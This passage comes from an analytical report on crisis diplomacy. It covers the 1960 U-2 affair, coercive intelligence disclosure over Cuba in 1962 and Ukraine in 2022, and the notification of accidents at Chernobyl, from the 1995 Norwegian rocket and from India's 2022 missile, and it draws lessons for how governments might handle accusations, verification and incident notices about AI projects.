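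On 7 May Khrushchev returned to the Supreme Soviet and revealed that Powers was alive and well in Moscow. He held up photographs from the plane's camera and said he had kept quiet to see what the Americans would invent. The State Department then conceded that a spy flight had probably taken place but said that nobody in Washington had authorised it.

The administration abandoned that position two days later, on 9 May, when Secretary of State Christian Herter announced that the president had approved gathering intelligence in general, though not particular missions. This was still misleading, given what Goodpaster had written on 25 April, and Eisenhower later instructed officials not to suggest that he had approved specific flights. On 11 May he defended the programme himself at a news conference.

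The next day he ordered an end to U-2 flights and to anything else the Soviets might find provocative. He gave the order privately, so Khrushchev set out for Paris knowing only what Americans had said in public. On 15 May Khrushchev told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that he would attend the summit only if the United States admitted violating Soviet sovereignty, condemned its own actions, held those responsible to account and withdrew its threat to continue the flights.

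At the opening session on 16 May, Eisenhower announced that he had suspended the flights for the rest of his presidency, but he refused to apologise. Khrushchev withdrew an invitation for Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union in June and left the conference.

### Spying, lying and admitting

The spying alone cannot explain why the summit collapsed. Khrushchev had prepared for it while the flights continued and had said nothing about the one on 9 April. The flight on 1 May gave him a captured pilot and the plane's wreckage, which turned a private humiliation into a grievance he could prove. According to the Soviet transcript of their meeting (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1960), de Gaulle told him that espionage was inevitable and that the Soviet Union did it too. Khrushchev replied that there were limits, and that a military plane was different from an ambassador who reported what he learned.

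The false denial gave Khrushchev a propaganda victory, but he did not break off relations over it. Two days after exposing the lie, he was friendly to Thompson and said he wanted Eisenhower to have a proper welcome in June. None of the four conditions he set in Paris concerned the weather story.

The lie did more harm by narrowing Eisenhower's choices. On 3 May the government could have said that it did not discuss intelligence matters. After 7 May it was hard for the same officials to claim that a subordinate had acted alone, because Khrushchev had just caught them inventing a story. That story had depended on the pilot being dead, yet the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told the National Security Council on 24 May that Powers had been told to reveal what he knew if captured, including that he worked for the CIA.

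Eisenhower called the first statement a blunder and told congressional leaders that it would have been a good idea to "count to ten". A government that denies stealing an AI model takes the same risk if the victim has secretly kept records of the theft and can wait for the denial before producing them.

Eisenhower's admission did the most direct damage to the summit. In a statement he had an interpreter read to de Gaulle, Khrushchev asked how he could negotiate when the American president had declared such flights to be official policy. He was still angry in September. According to the National Security Archive's *Minutes of the conversation between Comrade N. S. Khrushchev and U.S. Ambassador* (1960), he complained to Thompson that just before the Paris meeting the United States had announced a right to fly over Soviet territory.

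Eisenhower addressed part of this complaint by revealing that the flights had stopped. The demand for condemnation and punishment remained. A president could have met that demand by dismissing a CIA official, but by 16 May it applied to Eisenhower himself. He later joked to congressional leaders that if anyone deserved punishment, "they should punish me first".

Some Americans thought Eisenhower should have let somebody else take the blame. Thompson had advised on 7 May that the president should deny knowing about the flight if possible and take drastic steps to prevent another. Senator William Fulbright, who led the Senate's inquiry, also favoured disavowal. In July the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, told the American diplomat Charles Bohlen that an apology would have transformed Khrushchev's attitude. Menshikov had an interest in blaming Eisenhower, but his claim is consistent with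 Khrushchev's two earlier suggestions that others had sent the plane, which offered the president a way out.

Eisenhower replied to Fulbright that someone would have had to take responsibility, and that he would not disown the CIA. Claiming ignorance would also have been dangerous, because it would have told a nuclear rival that he did not control his own aircraft and given that rival more reason to fear an unauthorised attack. Khrushchev had said on 5 May that flights by American officers acting on their own would be especially worrying, and on 9 May he publicly asked what to think of a government in which such things could happen without permission. A leader who blames a rogue laboratory for a cyber operation against a rival would raise the same fear.

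The least harmful course was probably to refuse comment in public and tell Khrushchev in private that the flights had ended. Sergei Khrushchev, citing Michael Beschloss's history *Mayday*, writes that Eisenhower considered meeting Nikita Khrushchev in Paris before the sessions began, but Herter feared that it would look weak. Khrushchev arrived early, also hoping to talk, but the two men never had the conversation. Eisenhower's order of 12 May met one of Khrushchev's conditions three days before Khrushchev stated it to de Gaulle. The order might have had more effect if Khrushchev had heard of it before he committed himself.

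### Did Khrushchev want the summit to fail?

All this assumes that Khrushchev wanted an agreement in Paris. But according to the editorial commentary in the American diplomatic record, he exploited the incident to sabotage the meeting, and several officials suspected this at the time.

Khrushchev's main goal was a settlement on Berlin. In February he told the American diplomat Henry Cabot Lodge that he had great hopes for the summit and that relations would deteriorate if it produced nothing on Berlin. By May his prospects looked poor. In his telegram of 7 May, Thompson suggested that a visit to de Gaulle, a tough speech by an American official and a NATO statement might have convinced Khrushchev that he could make no progress. If so, Thompson suggested, he might be using the plane incident to prepare the public for a crisis over a separate peace treaty with East Germany. Thompson also thought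 that Khrushchev was genuinely offended, and did not claim to know which explanation was right.

Khrushchev's words lend this reading some support. On 5 May, before any American admission, he warned the Supreme Soviet that the talks might disappoint and said the world would know whom to blame. He also set a trap for Eisenhower less than two weeks before they were due to negotiate. Robert Amory of the CIA told the National Security Council about other possible motives, including anger among Soviet officers at recent troop cuts. But he doubted that Khrushchev faced serious opposition at home.

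Sergei Khrushchev insists that his father did not plan to disrupt the conference. He says that shortly before leaving for Paris, his father talked about taking Eisenhower on a boat trip on the Moskva River. A son's memory is not neutral evidence, but the friendly private remarks of 9 May support his account.

The two accounts are compatible. If Khrushchev expected little from the Paris summit, he had little to lose by walking out, and the American admission gave him a defensible reason to do so. By publicizing the incident, he had also made it harder to stay. He told de Gaulle that the Soviet people would lose respect for their government if he negotiated while American planes flew over Moscow, the sort of audience cost that Fearon describes. Because the talks may not have been promising, their collapse is weak evidence that an exposed spy flight can wreck a promising negotiation.

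### After the summit

Neither side used force over the affair, although Khrushchev threatened to strike foreign bases that supported further flights. The United States ran an alert on the night of 15 May, hours before the summit opened. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had suggested it as a test of long-range communications, and it quietly put more command staff on duty. Eisenhower worried afterwards that critics would portray it as a general military alert, and told officials to stress its limited scope.

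Soviet familiarity with U-2 flights probably helped keep the crisis calm. When the first U-2 appeared in 1956, Khrushchev feared that it might carry an atomic bomb, and his aircraft designers had to persuade him that such a light plane could carry little more than a camera. By 1960, Soviet air defences had tracked these flights for years. A state that detects an unfamiliar AI system in its networks would have no such experience.

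The affair did diplomatic damage. In June the Soviet bloc walked out of disarmament talks in Geneva. Norway and Pakistan protested to Washington over the use of their territory, and Herter dismissed the protests as perfunctory. But in October Norway obtained advance notice of American reconnaissance flights near the Soviet border that involved Norwegian territory.

A second incident tested how much the cover story had damaged American credibility. On 1 July the Soviet Union shot down an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane over the Barents Sea and rescued two of its six crew. Eisenhower's first worry was that the survivors might say they had been lost, in which case "we are in for it again". Washington said that the plane had never come closer than about 30 miles to Soviet territory, although Eisenhower and Herter had discussed whether publishing the distance would reveal how they tracked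 it. The UN Security Council rejected the Soviet complaint by nine votes to two, after rejecting the U-2 complaint by seven to two with two abstentions. Washington had evidently not lost its support there because of the lie, although the Council's pro-Western majority was easy to persuade.

Powers's mission was the last U-2 flight over the Soviet Union. Losing the flights hurt American intelligence less than it would have a few years earlier, because spy satellites began to replace them in August 1960. Khrushchev refused to forgive Eisenhower, but he met the next president, John F. Kennedy, in Vienna in June 1961. In 1962 the two governments exchanged Powers for Rudolf Abel, a Soviet spy whom the Americans had imprisoned.

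## Intelligence made public in a crisis: Cuba 1962 and Ukraine 2022

In the U-2 affair, Khrushchev had evidence that American officials' denials were false. Two years later the roles were reversed. On 14 October 1962 a U-2 photographed nuclear missile sites that Soviet troops were building in Cuba, while Soviet officials were assuring Washington that they had sent only defensive weapons there. President Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days, then announced it on television. In the winter of 2021–22 the United States and Britain also exposed a rival's secret preparations, this time for an invasion of Ukraine. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, but the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, went ahead with the invasion.

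Cuba in 1962 and Ukraine in 2022 are both cases of coercive disclosure, a term that Riemer and Sobelman (2019), in *Coercive Disclosure*, use for publishing secret intelligence to pressure an adversary into changing its behaviour. Even without an explicit threat, the release shows the adversary that somebody can see its plans and may be able to attack them. It also draws in other governments and the public, who are harder to ignore than a private messenger. In September 2018, for example, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed the UN General Assembly a map of three sites in Beirut where he said Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, was turning ordinary rockets into precision-guided missiles. Hezbollah cleared the sites within days but continued the project. Riemer and Sobelman conclude that disclosure is often not enough by itself and works better alongside credible threats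 and military force.

### Six days of secrecy over Cuba

Kennedy saw the photographs on 16 October, and that day he and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing the sites. Over the next five days, the air force told him that it could not promise to destroy every missile, and his advisers argued about how Khrushchev would respond to a surprise attack that killed Soviet soldiers. By 21 October he had chosen a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war. If the news had come out on the first day, Kennedy would have had to answer Congress and the press while he still favoured an air strike.

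More U-2 flights that week found further sites, including some for longer-range missiles. The delay also gave Washington time to move forces and prepare its allies, with whom it shared the intelligence to win support for the quarantine (Dylan and Maguire, 2022, *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*). Khrushchev, meanwhile, had no reason to issue an ultimatum or hide the sites better. When the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited the White House on 18 October and repeated that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive, Kennedy did not mention the photographs. Like Khrushchev in May 1960, he let the other side commit itself to a story he could disprove.

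Work on the missiles continued all week, so waiting was risky. The secret was also hard to keep. By 21 October American newspapers had much of the story, and Kennedy had to ask publishers to hold it. A president today would probably have less time. Dylan and Maguire point out that commercial satellite firms now release images that only intelligence agencies used to see, so outsiders can pressure a government to speak before it has decided what to do.

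### Public exposure and a private bargain

In his speech on 22 October, Kennedy revealed the missile sites, demanded that the Soviet Union remove the weapons and announced the quarantine. He warned that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack and would retaliate in full. Khrushchev could no longer finish the bases in secret and present them as an accomplished fact, and Kennedy would now face audience costs if he gave way. But Kennedy had set no deadline, and the quarantine let him apply pressure without firing first, so both leaders still had time to negotiate.

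The Organization of American States endorsed the quarantine the next day. Soviet officials accused Washington of inventing the threat. On 25 October the American ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, challenged his Soviet counterpart in the Security Council to deny that the missiles existed, and then displayed enlarged photographs of the sites. He needed good evidence because he had unknowingly misled the UN in April 1961. Just before the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs, he had shown it a picture of a plane that he believed Cuban defectors had flown, but the CIA had painted the plane to look Cuban.

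Even the photographs of 1962 needed experts to interpret them. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, later recalled that the first ones looked to him like a field cleared for farming. But analysts could point to launchers and missile trailers, and other governments' experts could check their claims. Publishing the pictures revealed little about sources and methods, because the Soviet Union had held the wreckage of a U-2 and its film since 1960.

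Soviet ships carrying weapons turned back before they reached the quarantine line, but the troops in Cuba kept working. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles only after a partly private negotiation. On 26 October Khrushchev offered in a confidential letter to withdraw them if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that it also remove its nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months, but that the United States would not admit to a trade and that Moscow must not mention one. On 28 October Khrushchev announced the withdrawal from Cuba. The United States removed the Jupiters by the end of April 1963.

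Kennedy kept his promise to remove the missiles from Turkey secret because Turkey was a NATO ally and wanted to keep them. A public trade would have suggested to other allies that Washington would trade away their defences under threat. It would also have looked like a reward for the Soviet deception that he had just exposed, two weeks before congressional elections. Kurizaki's argument that a private threat is easier to obey also applies to concessions, because a leader can privately make concessions that would be too politically damaging to make in public.

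After the speech and the photographs, Khrushchev could not keep the missiles quietly. The public pledge not to invade made it easier for him to remove them, because it gave him something to show for the retreat. It is less certain how much the secret promise about Turkey added, since Soviet records suggest that he was already prepared to settle for the pledge when he heard of the promise. The terms did not become fully public until the late 1980s, so for a generation many Americans believed that firmness alone had won.

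### Releasing secrets about Ukraine

American officials again kept the intelligence private at first. In mid-October 2021 they told President Joe Biden that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study published by the US Army War College, reports that Biden shared some of the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy two weeks later, and that only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In early November Biden sent the director of the CIA, William Burns, to Moscow to tell Putin that the United States knew about his preparations and to explain the consequences of an invasion. Putin was in Sochi and took the message by telephone. Burns came home believing that Putin had already decided to invade.

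Later that month the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, briefed NATO's ambassadors. French and German officials asked why Russia would invade with a force too small to occupy the country. Some of those present worried that a strong NATO reaction might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

The White House then decided to go public. In 2014 senior intelligence officials had stopped the Obama administration from revealing what it knew about the unmarked Russian soldiers seizing Crimea, as Dylan and Maguire recount, and Russia had used the confusion. Biden's staff also feared embarrassment if it came out later that they had known about an invasion and said nothing. *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) describes how they prepared the first big release. They found commercial satellite photographs that showed the same troops as the secret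 ones, added some details from the classified briefing and some public reporting, and gave the package to a *Washington Post* reporter. The story ran on 3 December and reported that Russia was planning an offensive as early as the beginning of 2022 with up to 175,000 troops.

For each release, White House staff proposed a piece of intelligence and explained what publishing it would achieve. The agency that collected it then either agreed on wording that concealed its source or refused. An office of fewer than ten people under Haines handled the requests. The White House learned to ask for single facts, maps or graphics instead of whole reports. The rules allowed only judgements that analysts held with high confidence. Britain began a similar process late in 2021, after its Joint Intelligence Committee judged an invasion "highly likely". One British insider said secret material could be on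 his desk one day and public the next.

The releases became more specific in the new year. In January Britain and the United States accused Russia of recruiting former Ukrainian officials for a puppet government. On 3 February American officials said that Russia was preparing to film a fake attack, with actors as victims, to justify an invasion. When an Associated Press reporter asked the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, for the evidence, Price repeated the allegation.

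The reporter's question reflected the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States and Britain justified with intelligence about weapons that did not exist. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre on strategic communications, observes that officials had presented that intelligence as fact beyond dispute. The memory of Iraq also contributed to French and German doubts in 2021. One response to that memory was to require high confidence in the intelligence. Independent analysts also helped, because they could compare claims about troop movements with satellite images and social media posts. But as Huminski (2023) notes in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, open sources can confirm where forces are but cannot reveal what leaders in the Kremlin intend.

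Price could have answered the reporter by producing an intercept or naming an informant, but that would have shown Russia which source to shut down. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read decrypted Soviet telegrams to Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union changed its codes, and Dylan and Maguire write that Britain's ability to read the most secret Soviet diplomatic traffic suffered for two decades. The releases of 2022 were far vaguer than Baldwin's, but Jones argues that even a carefully edited report reveals to the adversary which person or organisation the Americans are watching. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the United States or Britain lost any sources because of the 2022 releases.

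### What the releases achieved

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 despite the intelligence releases. *Open Secrets*, an essay from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, still judges them very effective because they helped the United States rally its allies before Russian falsehoods took hold.

The evidence that allies prepared earlier is fairly good. After a month of briefings, the sceptical governments agreed to plan for an invasion that they still did not expect. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) explains that the warnings strengthened the case in London for sending Ukraine anti-tank weapons. The National Intelligence University (2024), a US government institution, reports that releasing intelligence early also helped allies to plan evacuation routes, find alternative suppliers and work together on cyber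 defence.

There is less evidence that the intelligence changed minds. French military intelligence accepted that an attack was coming only on the evening before it began. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion started, and special forces reportedly had to get him out. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, spoke more sternly to Russia in February than he had in December, but he would not publicly threaten to cancel the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline until Russia recognised Ukraine's breakaway regions. The invasion probably did more to unite the allies than anything Washington had published. The effect of the public releases is also hard to separate from that of the private briefings, which contained more detail. Dylan and Maguire think publicity helped by giving legislators and journalists in France and Germany a reason to press their governments.

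The public warnings damaged Ukraine's economy, by over $15 billion according to estimates. President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Biden to "calm down the messaging" because talk of war was frightening investors. He also feared that people would flee and leave the country easier to conquer. Gustafson et al. write that political concerns also kept the army's commander, Valery Zaluzhny, from mobilising as fast as he wanted. The warnings of a full invasion were correct, but Ukraine's government did not fully believe them. Its planners expected the main attack in the east, and Russian forces outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by twelve to one.

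Washington's second claim is that it spoiled Russia's pretexts. After an explosion in the separatist region of Donetsk on 18 February, local leaders called for Russian military help. Western governments had heard about such a scheme two weeks earlier, and Calabresi found that the episode gave Russia no diplomatic cover. But Huminski points out that Russia may not have needed a pretext, or may have meant it for a domestic audience, and that the releases had much less influence in countries such as India and China.

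American officials also say that the disclosures delayed the invasion. The White House spokesman John Kirby told Calabresi that they "bought at least a week", and a commentary from Tufts University quotes Secretary of State Antony Blinken saying the same. Both men had reason to think well of the policy. The timing has another possible explanation, because Western intelligence reportedly indicated that China had asked Russia to wait until the Beijing Winter Olympics ended on 20 February.

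American officials had thought an attack likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February. No attack came on either day. The forecasts may have been wrong, or publicity may have led Russia to postpone. Dylan and Maguire describe an older example from 1961, when Britain sent troops to Kuwait because it expected an Iraqi attack, and none came. A government whose warning prevents an attack may therefore appear to have raised a false alarm, which makes its next warning less credible.

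### Why exposure moved Khrushchev but not Putin

Khrushchev's plan depended on secrecy far more than Putin's did. Khrushchev wanted the missiles ready before Washington found them, so discovery alone did much of the damage to his plan. Russia did little to hide its deployments near Ukraine, according to The Intercept (2022), though it concealed the decision to use them. Exposure could deprive Putin of surprise and a plausible excuse, but his army could still cross the border.

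The threats behind the two disclosures also differed. American warships surrounded Cuba, and Khrushchev had reason to fear an invasion within days. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine and threatened economic sanctions, which Russia had prepared for by building up financial reserves. In a 2023 article, Riemer and Sobelman acknowledge that coercive disclosure can fail against an opponent who is determined or resilient to public and international pressure, and Putin seems to have been both.

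The Ukraine crisis also produced no bargain like the one over Turkey. In January 2022 the United States offered talks on missiles and military exercises, but it refused Russia's central demand that NATO rule out Ukrainian membership. An acceptable concession probably would not have satisfied Putin. Huminski thinks that little short of Ukraine's capitulation would have stopped him.

Dylan and Maguire ask whether publicity made matters worse by leaving Putin unable to back down without losing face. He probably could have backed down. Russia had denied throughout that it meant to invade, so he only had to send the troops home and mock the Americans for their hysteria. In mid-February Russia even announced, falsely, that some units were leaving. Khrushchev had a harder time backing down because the missiles in the photographs existed and he had to be seen removing them, which is why he needed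 the pledge on Cuba. Retreat is therefore harder for a state caught with something already built, because it can't make its denial come true and needs a concession it can point to.

Disclosure can go wrong in ways other than cornering the rival. Riemer and Podeh (2026), in *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, studied Israel's publicity campaign in the early 1960s against German scientists working on Egypt's missiles. They conclude that such campaigns can achieve too little, have unintended effects or do political damage to the state that runs them. Riemer (2022), in *First an Inch, then a Mile*, identifies weakened deterrence as another risk. This could happen, for example, if a government publishes what it knows and then does nothing more, leading the rival to expect nothing worse than exposure.

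### Making the case about an AI project

Suppose a government learns that a rival is secretly training an AI model to shut down the government's power grid in a war. To repeat what Kennedy did, the government would have to show that the project exists, that the model can shut down the grid, and that the rival's leaders want it for that purpose.

Satellite pictures could show a large data centre with its power lines and cooling equipment, but the same building could be training a model to forecast the weather. In Ukraine, analysts drew their conclusions from supporting details such as field hospitals and blood supplies, which an army is unlikely to move to a border for a bluff. An accuser in the AI case would need a similar detail, one that is expensive and has no innocent use. A working replica of the victim's grid controls, connected to the data centre, might qualify. But it would be indoors,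 and the accuser could probably show it only by exposing the agent who had seen it.

Ability is harder to prove. Gustafson and his co-authors observe that analysts can count tanks and aircraft well but struggle to judge how an army will fight. The same American agencies that foresaw the invasion expected Kyiv to fall within days. Counting a rival's chips is a similarly poor guide to what its model can do. The best proof would be a copy of the model, which neutral experts could test. But producing the copy would admit a theft and lead the rival to fix the weakness that had allowed it. The rival could also claim that the accuser had built or altered the model, and the tests alone would not show who had trained it or why.

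The accuser would still have to show the leaders' purpose, and the evidence for that would be documents, intercepts or an informant's word. All of these are sensitive, and a rival can call any of them fake. Like Price, the accuser would be asking people to trust a government whose claims about Iraq they remember. Showing the raw evidence to a few allies in confidence would probably work better than publishing a summary, since edited intelligence left the French and German governments unconvinced in 2021. But sharing raw evidence would also put the source in more danger.

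An accuser can build credibility by predicting events that others can check, as Washington did when it described the staged attack before the explosion in Donetsk. An accuser in an AI incident might announce that its rival will disconnect a particular data centre from the public internet within a month. The rival could then discredit the accusation by leaving the data centre connected and moving the work elsewhere.

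Even a rival that accepted the charge and agreed to stop would have trouble proving it had stopped. In November 1962 American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles on the decks of the ships taking them home. But a government that deletes an AI model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy on a portable drive. The accuser would have little reason to reward a retreat it could not confirm, so the rival would have less reason to retreat.

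## Telling other states about accidents: Chernobyl 1986, Norway 1995 and India 2022

The state that knows most about an accident is usually the one responsible, so it exposes itself by telling others, whereas in Cuba and Ukraine one government exposed what another was hiding. The Soviet Union waited almost three days to admit that a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. Norway announced a research rocket five weeks before launching it in 1995, but the announcement never reached the Russian radar crews who tracked the rocket. India took two days to acknowledge that it had fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022.

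### The duty that the superpowers accepted in 1971

Long before Chernobyl, the United States and the Soviet Union had promised to tell each other about certain accidents. During the strategic arms limitation talks that began in 1969, both delegations worried that a malfunction or an unauthorised act could start a war, and a working group drafted rules for exchanging information. This work led to the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971), which took effect the day it was signed.

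The agreement requires each side to notify the other "immediately" of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon must also try to disarm or destroy it. Each side must also notify the other immediately if its missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with the system or its communications, and this could lead to war. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The agreement has no expiry date.

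Because the duty covers "unexplained" incidents, a state cannot wait until its investigators have found the cause before notifying the other side. If its warning radars stopped working, it would have to tell the government it suspected of disabling them. Similar wording would suit a notification about an AI system that starts behaving strangely.

Each side decides for itself whether an incident could lead to war, and the agreement sets no penalty for staying silent. It also binds only two states. In April 1986 the Soviet Union had a duty to warn the United States about a stray warhead, but it had no comparable agreement with Sweden about a reactor fire.

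### Sixty-eight hours of silence over Chernobyl

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Early reports to Moscow understated the damage, so Soviet leaders may not have grasped it that morning. By the next day they knew enough to evacuate Pripyat, the town next to the plant. Buses began taking almost 50,000 people out at 2 p.m. on 27 April, but the Soviet government still had not told neighbouring states about the accident.

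Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident by itself. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl. The managers suspected a leak at their own plant and sent hundreds of staff away. Then other Swedish monitoring stations reported similar readings, and the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow about the radiation but learned nothing.

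At about 9 p.m. that day, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. It acknowledged that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl and that the government had set up a commission. It did not give the date of the accident or any radiation levels.

The delay could have harmed people's health. Iodine protects the thyroid best when taken before exposure or soon afterwards, but Poland did not begin giving it to children until 29 April.

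It also made true statements hard to believe. Soviet officials announced two deaths, which was correct at the time, while an American news agency reported 2,000. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not address the public until 14 May. He accused Western governments and media of spreading lies about the accident, but he also proposed an international system for promptly warning of nuclear accidents. Soviet credibility recovered somewhat in August, when Soviet scientists described the accident at length to foreign experts in Vienna, but their account still put too much of the blame on the plant's operators and too little on the reactor's design.

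The silence damaged trust and trade (the European Community suspended food imports from Eastern Europe), but it did not create a military crisis. Nobody mistook the accident for an attack. Foreign scientists could tell without Soviet help that the mixture of radioactive substances in the air came from a reactor and not a bomb. A power grid failure caused by a faulty AI system may leave no such evidence, and a neighbour would then depend much more on what the responsible state told it.

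### What the Early Notification Convention requires

Governments adopted a treaty on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces its text. A state must give notice when an accident has released or will probably release radioactive material, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could affect safety in another state. The facilities and activities listed in the convention include every nuclear reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of nuclear fuel. A state must also report accidents at private companies under its jurisdiction.

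The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through it, the countries that may be affected, giving the accident's type, time and, where appropriate, exact location. Soon afterwards it must send the information those countries need to protect themselves, such as the size and composition of the release, the weather, measurements from the surrounding area and a forecast. It must give the "assumed or established" cause, so it cannot wait for a finished inquiry, and it must send updates as the emergency develops. Every member keeps a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

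These rules would have obliged the Soviet Union to send a notice by 27 April at the latest, because by then it was evacuating a town because of an open, burning reactor and could hardly have expected the release to stop at its border. It might still not have complied. The convention sets no radiation level that triggers the duty, so the state with the accident makes the first judgement, and it sets no penalty for failing to notify. Members can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

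The negotiations moved quickly in large part because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases in 1985, which gave diplomats a starting point. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that experts had long understood the danger, but that governments accepted new obligations only after a disaster. They conclude from crises in finance, cybersecurity and public health that such reforms work best when institutions and technical expertise already exist, and they recommend drafting AI agreements now for use after a crisis. Chernobyl fits this advice, but the problem was also unusually clear, because governments could agree on what a radioactive release was and measure it. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that allies and rivals still disagree over basic facts about AI.

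The convention's list does not include nuclear weapons. A separate article provides only that states "may notify" others of accidents outside the list. During the negotiations, some governments wanted a duty to report every nuclear accident, but the nuclear powers would not accept such a duty for their weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers instead declared that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

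The required contents of a notice help to explain their refusal. A state that reported the exact place and nature of a weapons accident would reveal where it kept or moved its bombs, and American policy was to neither confirm nor deny where its weapons were. Governments publicise where their power stations are, but not where their bombers are patrolling. The nuclear powers did accept some disclosure about their military, since "any nuclear reactor wherever located" can include a submarine's reactor.

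The convention's exemption leaves a gap even with the 1971 agreement. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain, and two of its hydrogen bombs scattered plutonium on farmland. Had both agreements been in force, the 1971 agreement would have required a message to Moscow only if the crash could have led to war, and the convention would have let Washington decide whether to warn Spain's neighbours. An AI convention that exempted military systems would leave a similar gap.

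### A Norwegian notice that did not reach the radar crews

On 21 December 1994 Norway told Russia and other countries through diplomatic channels that scientists would soon launch a rocket to study the northern lights. They launched it on the morning of 25 January 1995 from Andøya, an island off Norway's north-western coast. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was far larger than Norway's usual research rockets and climbed to about 1,450 kilometres.

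Russian crews at the Olenegorsk early-warning radar, on the Kola Peninsula, saw a fast object rising from a region where American submarines patrolled. It flew like a Trident, a submarine-launched nuclear missile that could have reached Moscow in roughly ten minutes. A single missile was unlikely to be a full attack, but Russian planners feared that an enemy might explode one warhead high above them to blind their radars before the main strike. The crews reported the object, and the alarm reached the top of the armed forces. After several minutes of tracking, officers saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen.

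Russian officials received the notice, but it did not reach the soldiers who needed it. Norway had no way of knowing this, because the sender of a diplomatic note gets no confirmation that it has reached the radar stations. Even if the soldiers had seen the note, it would not have been enough to identify the rocket, because it gave a period of weeks for the launch. They would still have had to recognise this object as the expected rocket. A message on the day with the time and direction of the launch would have made that much easier.

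The next day President Boris Yeltsin told reporters that he had for the first time used his "black suitcase", which carries the communications equipment for authorising a nuclear strike. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, later called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Those who share his alarm stress that Russian leaders had only minutes to decide and that the false warning resembled an attack they had planned for.

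Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms control negotiator, thought the danger was much smaller. In his view, the command system passed on an ambiguous warning and the leaders waited for better information, as the procedures intended. Russian satellites watching the American missile fields showed no launches. Other sceptics suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated his own part. His army was doing badly in Chechnya, which gave him reason to appear in command.

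The sceptics have the better explanation of why Russia did not fire. Relations with the West were fairly good, a single rocket is weak evidence of an all-out attack, and its course soon ruled out Moscow as a target. But Norway controlled none of these circumstances. Losing the same notice would have been more dangerous during a confrontation, or with the satellites out of service.

The superpowers already had a better way to notify each other of their own launches. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) extended earlier promises that had covered only some strategic missiles. It requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and area of impact, sent between centres staffed around the clock. It did not apply to a Norwegian science rocket. The 1971 agreement mentioned unidentified objects on warning systems, so Moscow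 could have asked Washington about the rocket, but a denial from the suspected attacker might not have reassured anybody in the few minutes available.

A state that tests an AI system near a rival's networks could repeat Norway's mistake by informing only the rival's foreign ministry. The notice must reach the people monitoring those networks, with enough detail for them to recognize the test.

### An Indian missile lands in Pakistan

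On 9 March 2022, an Indian missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging some buildings but hurting no one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) concludes that it was very likely a BrahMos, a cruise missile that flies at almost three times the speed of sound. Pakistan's air force detected the missile over India at 6:43 p.m. local time. The missile crossed the border three minutes later and crashed at 6:50.

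India could hardly have warned Pakistan before the missile landed, but it could have explained the launch a few minutes later. An explanation would have been useful because Pakistan grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert. The two armies' directors general of military operations had used their hotline a year earlier to renew a ceasefire, and had promised then to use it to clear up any misunderstanding. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed people who said that India did not call, and that its air force concentrated on shutting down its missile systems to prevent another launch.

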